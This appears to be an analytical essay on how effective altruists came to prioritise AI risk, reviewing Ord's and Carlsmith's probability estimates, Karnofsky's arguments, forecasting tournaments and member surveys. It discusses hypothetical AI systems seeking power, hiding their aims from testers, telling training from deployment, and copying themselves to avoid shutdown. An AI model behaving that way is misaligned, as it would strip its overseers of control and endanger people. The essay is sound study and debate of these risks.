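The 50% is the chance that somebody builds AI more intelligent than humans this century. Ord knew the field (his first degree was in computer science), and in surveys, AI experts and the public had both put the chance at about half. The 20% is the chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He had no survey for this second figure. He reasoned that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, so building something with greater abilities puts that control in doubt. He added that people trying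 to make AI safe were finding it extremely difficult.

The 20% has much weaker support than the 50%. People often go into AI safety because they already expect the problem to be hard, so their pessimism is not independent evidence that it is. Ord acknowledged how little evidence he had. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the numbers were his subjective estimates and that readers of his chapters wouldn't have to agree with them. His book also called the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative", a line that the host of a later podcast, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, read to him.

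Ord gave his highest estimate to AI, the most speculative danger. For natural dangers, he could use the historical record. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and at a 1% risk of extinction per century their chance of surviving that long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be far below 1% per century. There is no such record for AI more intelligent than humans, so no similar evidence limits its estimate. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that Ord's estimates were higher for dangers with fewer precedents, and Ord agreed that there was a strong connection.

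Ord saw no reason to start out almost certain that humans would stay in charge if somebody built something more intelligent than them, and he would have accepted a starting figure anywhere between 5% and 95%. He thought the sceptic's practice of starting near zero and waiting for proof was a habit of scientific debate, useful for keeping out false claims but a poor guide to what is likely. This is a fair answer to someone who insists on zero, but it also means that most of his 10% estimate comes from a starting point that the evidence has barely changed. Ord himself said that such estimates could shift the most with new information.

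He also said that someone who preferred 2% to his 10% wouldn't disagree with him much, because both numbers call for similar action. But 2% would rank AI below engineered pandemics. Ord's caption to the table warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If AI were three times too high and pandemics three times too low, the two would swap places. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, called even that margin surprisingly narrow. Its author was also unsure whether "unaligned AI" meant only machines that seize power for themselves or also included obedient machines controlled by a tyrant. On the narrower reading, the total risk from AI would be higher than one in ten.

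Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of his numbers had moved far, although AI had changed a good deal. His book had focused on a scenario from Yudkowsky and Bostrom in which an agent pursues a goal against human resistance, which suited the game-playing systems of the late 2010s. By February 2024 the leading systems were language models, which are not inherently agents and are trained on an enormous amount of text about what humans value, so he thought the scenario no longer directly applied. He still expected people to turn language models into agents, as companies have since done. He also thought competition between the largest technology companies had increased the risk, while government interest had reduced it. These changes may roughly cancel out, but they also fit the pattern Adamczewski had described, in which the estimate stays the same even as the reasons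 for it change.

### The "Most Important Century"

In 2021 Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of blog posts that the twenty-first century could be the most important in history. He began with economic growth. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposed that the world economy grows by 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of

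1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so every atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Growth must therefore eventually slow to a stop, speed up until it reaches a limit, or end in collapse.

Some readers objected that people might keep making life better without using more material. Karnofsky defended the calculation in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. A bigger difficulty is that we can learn little about this century from a limit 8,200 years away. For his argument about this century, Karnofsky relied on the longer history of economic growth, which has sped up greatly over thousands of years. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy had fitted a curve to this history that implied explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. But growth has been fairly steady for several generations, and Karnofsky acknowledged an open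 debate about whether Roodman had chosen the right kind of curve.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considered how the curve could keep going if AI did essentially all scientific and technological research. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but a company can copy a program as soon as it has the computers to run it. More AI researchers would produce better technology and more wealth, which would pay for more computers to run still more AI researchers. Growth may have worked similarly for most of history, as new ideas produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas.

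Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, then estimated when transformative AI would arrive. He drew on several forecasts, three of which appear here above his own:

| Basis of the forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Cotra's report | over 10% | 50% (by 2055) | 80% |
| Only the length of AI research so far and the effort put into it | 8% | 13% | 20% |
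| Karnofsky's own estimate | over 10% | 50% | about 67% |

The main influence on his estimate was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks humans do. The answer is vastly larger if the brain's training includes the whole of evolution and not just the learning a person does in one childhood. She gave weight to several possible answers, then estimated how fast computation would get cheaper and how much somebody would pay for it, to find the year when the training would become affordable. The result was sensitive to her assumptions. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes her probabilities for 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% as a best guess and 45% on aggressive ones.

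The last step was about the stakes. In *The most important century sequence introduction*, Karnofsky wrote that whoever or whatever was in charge after such an explosion, perhaps people running on computers or misaligned AI, might build a stable civilisation that filled the galaxy for billions of years. He admitted that this sounded "wild", and said that for many years this had been his biggest reason for doubting it.

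Karnofsky changed his mind because the alternatives seemed wild too. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he imagined a conservative who thinks humanity will need another 100,000 years to start settling the galaxy. The galaxy is more than 13 billion years old, so on a chart of its history the conservative's date and Karnofsky's would fall in the same place. Both think people alive today come at the very beginning of the galaxy's settlement. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to be confident that no civilisation from Earth will ever spread through the galaxy, which takes strong views about the limits of technology or the certainty of extinction.

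This is a good reply to people who dismiss the idea because it sounds grandiose. But it gives no reason to prefer this century to one of the next thousand, and Karnofsky conceded that the conservative view is less urgent for people alive now. The case for acting soon therefore depends on the timelines.

He also conceded that no body of experts supported him, since no academic field studies when transformative AI will arrive, and he agreed with critics who found the discussion small, homogeneous and insular. He argued that waiting for a consensus could waste the time when action would help most, as it might have at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Open Philanthropy had also paid outside experts to review most of the reports he relied on, and in his judgement none had found a fatal flaw. But its own staff had written many of those reports. In the introduction to the series, he traced much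 of his thinking to Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and said Bostrom and Yudkowsky had greatly influenced it. His agreement with others in the same circle is therefore weaker evidence than if they had all reached their conclusions independently.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, did the most to answer the complaint that the argument was loose. His April 2021 report covers only one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith broke the argument for this risk into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

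| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands what power would gain it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that would not seek power are much harder to build than versions that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
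| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third and fifth premises the lowest probabilities. On the third, he expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any conditions. But a system only has to behave well under the conditions it meets, and he thought testing would expose many of the bad systems unless they hid their aims. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control, and that damage on that scale might finally make governments act.

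The final estimate is sensitive to these two premises. Doubling both to 80% raises it to 21%, and halving both to 20% lowers it to 1.3%. Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Expecting advanced AI sooner could account for most of the increase, since setting the first two premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 9.9%.

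Laying the argument out in steps let critics dispute a particular one and gave researchers something specific to look for. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched its claims to Carlsmith's premises. It claimed, for example, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, that some will develop goals at odds with human ones, and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve those goals. Experiments can provide much more direct evidence about claims like these than about the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.

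### Disputes over the estimate

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, thought Carlsmith's answer was far too low. He partly blamed the method, because people are reluctant to give a premise more than about 90%, so each added premise tends to lower the answer. If six premises each deserve 90%, the chance that all are true is 53%, but a cautious person who gives each one 75% will get 18%. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards have failed, and that should raise the probability of the next step.

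Carlsmith had anticipated both problems. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He more or less admitted that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false, and would have added a percentage point or two for that. But he noted that an argument with few premises can obscure necessary steps. Soares's objection is a good reason to distrust a low estimate that comes from a long chain of premises, but the right estimate still depends on how likely each step is.

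Thorstad, who had criticised Bostrom's arithmetic about future lives, thinks the estimates are too high. His paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* disputes the intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Chipmakers, for example, needed many times more researchers than in the 1970s to keep doubling the density of their chips. He adds that the slowest step in a machine's self-improvement, such as building hardware, would hold back the rest. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance would rise along with intelligence.

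This weakens Karnofsky's argument more than Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's six premises don't include an intelligence explosion, although slower progress would give people more time to correct mistakes and so should lower the probability of the fifth. Karnofsky's argument requires the number of AI systems doing research to grow faster than research gets harder. Their number can grow much faster than the number of human researchers, but Thorstad doubts that this would be enough.

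Thorstad also thinks that estimates like these are much larger than the arguments behind them justify. Carlsmith did not consider his own estimate precise. It moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind, and he published numbers mainly because a phrase like "significant risk" would have obscured his view. He also had a doubt that rearranging the premises could not remove, because the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues, most of whom were in that circle because they already worried about it. He had tried to allow for this in his estimate, but only in a vague way. In 2022 the organisers of a forecasting tournament put the question to people outside that circle.

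## Outside forecasts, member surveys and the dispute over money, 2022 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, of whom 80 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant fields, and 89 were "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The questions in those contests were mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead.

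Participants forecast alone at first, then joined teams, argued in writing and revised their forecasts. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to check forecasts about extinction, so they asked each participant to predict the others' forecasts, and paid bonuses to people who did this well and wrote persuasive arguments.

The table shows median forecasts of the chance of disaster by 2100. The figures for AI come from Hadshar, those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and those for engineered pathogens from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* "Extinction" includes any disaster that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" means one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

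| Danger | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts on that danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |

Both groups thought AI was the most likely of the three to cause extinction, although the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. The 2008 Oxford questionnaire had shown a similar pattern, in which AI stood out because respondents expected an AI catastrophe to leave few survivors.

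The superforecasters' ranking is more useful than the experts', because the same people judged all three dangers. The experts' figures come from separate panels of 29 people for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and seven for pathogens, and specialists may overrate the danger they study. The organisers also asked about pathogens in a separate survey with no discussion, because they feared participants would come up with dangerous ideas.

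The superforecasters came closest to Ord on nuclear war, the danger with the longest track record, which they put at 0.074% and he put at 0.1%. Their figure was about one twenty-sixth of his 10% for AI and about one three-hundredth of his estimate for engineered pathogens. However, Ord's estimates covered existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, and a slightly longer period.

Despite their low estimate, the superforecasters still wanted to spend more on AI. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked, at the end of the tournament, how they would allocate $50 billion if nobody was yet spending anything. They apparently thought AI was more neglected than nuclear risk.

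### How far outside the circle?

Many of the experts had some connection to effective altruism. The organisers had advertised partly through organisations that work on existential risk. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually interested in the subject.

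Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a parallel survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the Institute's staff thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody had tested it on them. The participants' ranking of the dangers is probably more reliable than any of their percentages.

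Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the groups. In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could do all human work or had changed the economy just as profoundly. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered this survey.

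Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on long-run questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried the others were. Participants who were better at guessing other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because superforecasters are a small social group and were mainly better at predicting one another's forecasts.

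### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people, this time on AI alone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned about it. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI since the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

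Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They also mostly agreed that AI would become powerful. Both groups saw around a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

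The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be difficult, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, such as Carlsmith's, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system. The two groups' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, were fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

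Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the sides closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would show that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain after several more years of evidence, at least on the questions these participants thought of.

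### What the forecasters got wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

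This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to discount their views on extinction, because their estimates stayed near 1% even when they were told to assume advanced AI by 2070. Across all the questions, which also covered topics such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views of long-run risk, so the results so far do not show whose estimate of extinction to trust.

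### What members put first

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, now runs the movement's survey. Global poverty clearly led in 2015, but AI had caught up by 2024, when about 1,850 people answered. Respondents could give several causes the same rating, and 35% called AI a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70% rated each of these two causes as at least a near-top priority. Biosecurity followed at 62%. Respondents therefore put AI ahead of the other existential risks but only level with global health and poverty, which is not an existential risk.

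On average, the survey's respondents said the movement should give 35.0% of its resources to longtermist causes, 36.6% to causes that help people in the near term and 24.3% to animals. The best predictor of a person's priorities was how involved they were in the movement. Highly engaged respondents favored giving 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents favored 29.7% and 45.8%.

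Rationalists have also turned towards AI, but their surveys don't measure the change well. LessWrong's 2023 survey, which had 558 responses, included a question about whether it had been good for the world that the site had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" over three years. The average answer was 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. This confirms that AI had become a dominant topic there and that most respondents approved. But the result isn't comparable with answers to the 2011 and 2012 questions about the most likely disaster, because somebody could welcome the articles and still think a plague more likely. About 28% of respondents also called themselves effective altruists and another 35% said they "sorta" were, so the two communities' surveys partly cover the same people.

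### Persuasion or recruitment

AI could have risen in these surveys because members changed their minds or because new members arrived already convinced. Hurford and Barnett (2017) could partly separate these explanations by matching 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 (19.6%) had promoted AI to a top or near-top priority and seven (3.8%) had demoted it. Nine had promoted global poverty and 17 had demoted it.

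In 2017, newcomers to effective altruism favoured AI less than veterans did, which suggests that recruiting people already convinced about AI was not the main cause of the shift towards it. About half of those who had discovered effective altruism by 2013 considered AI at least a near-top priority, and support was lower among those who came later. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* (2019) also found that about 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining, most of them leaving global poverty.

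Recruitment still mattered. In 2019, the odds that a LessWrong member would call AI a top priority were 2.5 times those of other respondents, after controlling for several other differences. People who had joined the movement through 80,000 Hours were also more likely to favour AI. If members who disliked the turn to AI quit and stopped answering surveys, the results from the 184 people whom Hurford and Barnett followed would make the arguments look more persuasive than they were. The link between engagement and favouring AI is also hard to interpret, because either could lead to the other.

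The forecasting experiments raise further doubt about how much the arguments themselves persuaded people. Superforecasters spent months with the same arguments, with money at stake, and barely changed their forecasts. Effective altruists who changed their minds had usually had years to consider the arguments, but they spent those years among people they trusted, many of whom already worried about AI. The surveys show that individuals changed their minds, but not how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from the people around them.

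### Leaders and money

Mollie Gleiberman, a critic of effective altruism at the University of Antwerp, argues that its leaders have used global poverty as a public face to attract people whom they then steer towards AI and longtermism. If she is right, leaders would have turned to AI before members did, and members would have resisted. The timing fits, since Karnofsky had made AI a major priority by 2016, when members still ranked poverty first. At a meeting of the movement's leaders in 2019, participants wanted to give AI a larger share than ordinary respondents did four years later.

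The evidence for resistance is weaker. In a smaller survey of roughly 600 people in the winter of 2023 to 2024, respondents said on average that 23.2% of resources should go to AI and 29.7% to global health and development. Those shares were higher for AI and lower for global health than the movement's estimated spending in 2019. Spending on AI had grown since then, so the comparison is imperfect, but the answers don't suggest that leaders had pushed these members toward AI against their will. Gleiberman's account better fits the less engaged members, who still prefer poverty and climate change. It also doesn't require anyone to be insincere, since leaders who believed they had found a more important problem would have tried to persuade people of it.

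Other critics focus more on money. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as a field that a few donors and a close-knit community built through grants, prizes, courses and online forums. In their account, the field's researchers produce forecasts and papers that support its premises, and donors then cite this work as a reason to give more. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who regard effective altruism and longtermism as parts of a wider utopian ideology, argue that the same ideas and wealthy backers drive the race to build advanced AI. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which gives their argument some support.

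Money cannot explain where the worry came from. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were making the case when hardly anyone would fund it, and AI tied for first as a cause of extinction in the Oxford questionnaire seven years before Open Philanthropy's first large grant in the field. That grant followed Karnofsky's change of mind. But most of AI's rise among members came after the money. This timing doesn't show whether grants made the cause more attractive by creating jobs, research and prestige, or whether members were responding to AI systems, which improved greatly over the same years.

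The charge that the field confirms its own premises is easier to check. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 project in which sceptics and worried participants debated AI risk, and its staff helped find the worried participants, so their median forecast of 20% is weak evidence of what a neutral group of experts would think. But Open Philanthropy's money also paid 11 sceptics to examine the case for weeks, and the project published their forecast of 0.12%. A funder that only wanted agreement would not have supported this. The funding probably had more influence on who worked on the question, and how many people did, than on what any one study found.

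### The priority without longtermism

In 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its main effort to helping people work on the risks of advanced AI. That October William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, argued that the movement should take on the whole transition to a world with such AI, including problems such as extreme concentrations of power and the moral status of AI systems, as well as keeping AI under control.

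Many supporters now say that they don't need longtermism to justify this. If AI could kill everyone within a decade or two, most of the victims would be people who are already alive. Suppose, for illustration, that a malaria charity saves a life for $5,000, so that a billion dollars saves 200,000 people. With about 8 billion people alive, spending the billion on AI would save as many in expectation if it cut the risk of extinction by

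200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000025, or 0.0025 percentage points.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 at 1.1%, so the money would have to remove about 1/440 of that risk. The superforecasters put it at 0.03%, so the money would have to remove one twelfth. A billion dollars might plausibly achieve the smaller reduction, but a cut of one twelfth would be a remarkable achievement. If future generations are not counted, AI's priority depends much more on whose forecast is right and on how much any of this work reduces the risk, a question that troubled Karnofsky in 2012.

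The two ideas are less separate among members than in the argument. Between 2022 and 2024, members' rating of AI rose while their agreement with longtermism fell very slightly. But respondents who rated AI highly in 2024 were much more likely to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most, and they gave a larger share of resources to longtermist causes.

The people who lead work on existential risk are again changing their reasons for putting AI first. In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey before an invitation-only meeting on existential risk. They gave a median 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100, and a median date of 2033 for an even chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The organisers had invited people who already worked on these dangers, so the 25%, like the concerned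 group's 20%, is not an outside check. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents slightly favoured spending less on the danger that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made famous, that an AI would take over to pursue its own goals.
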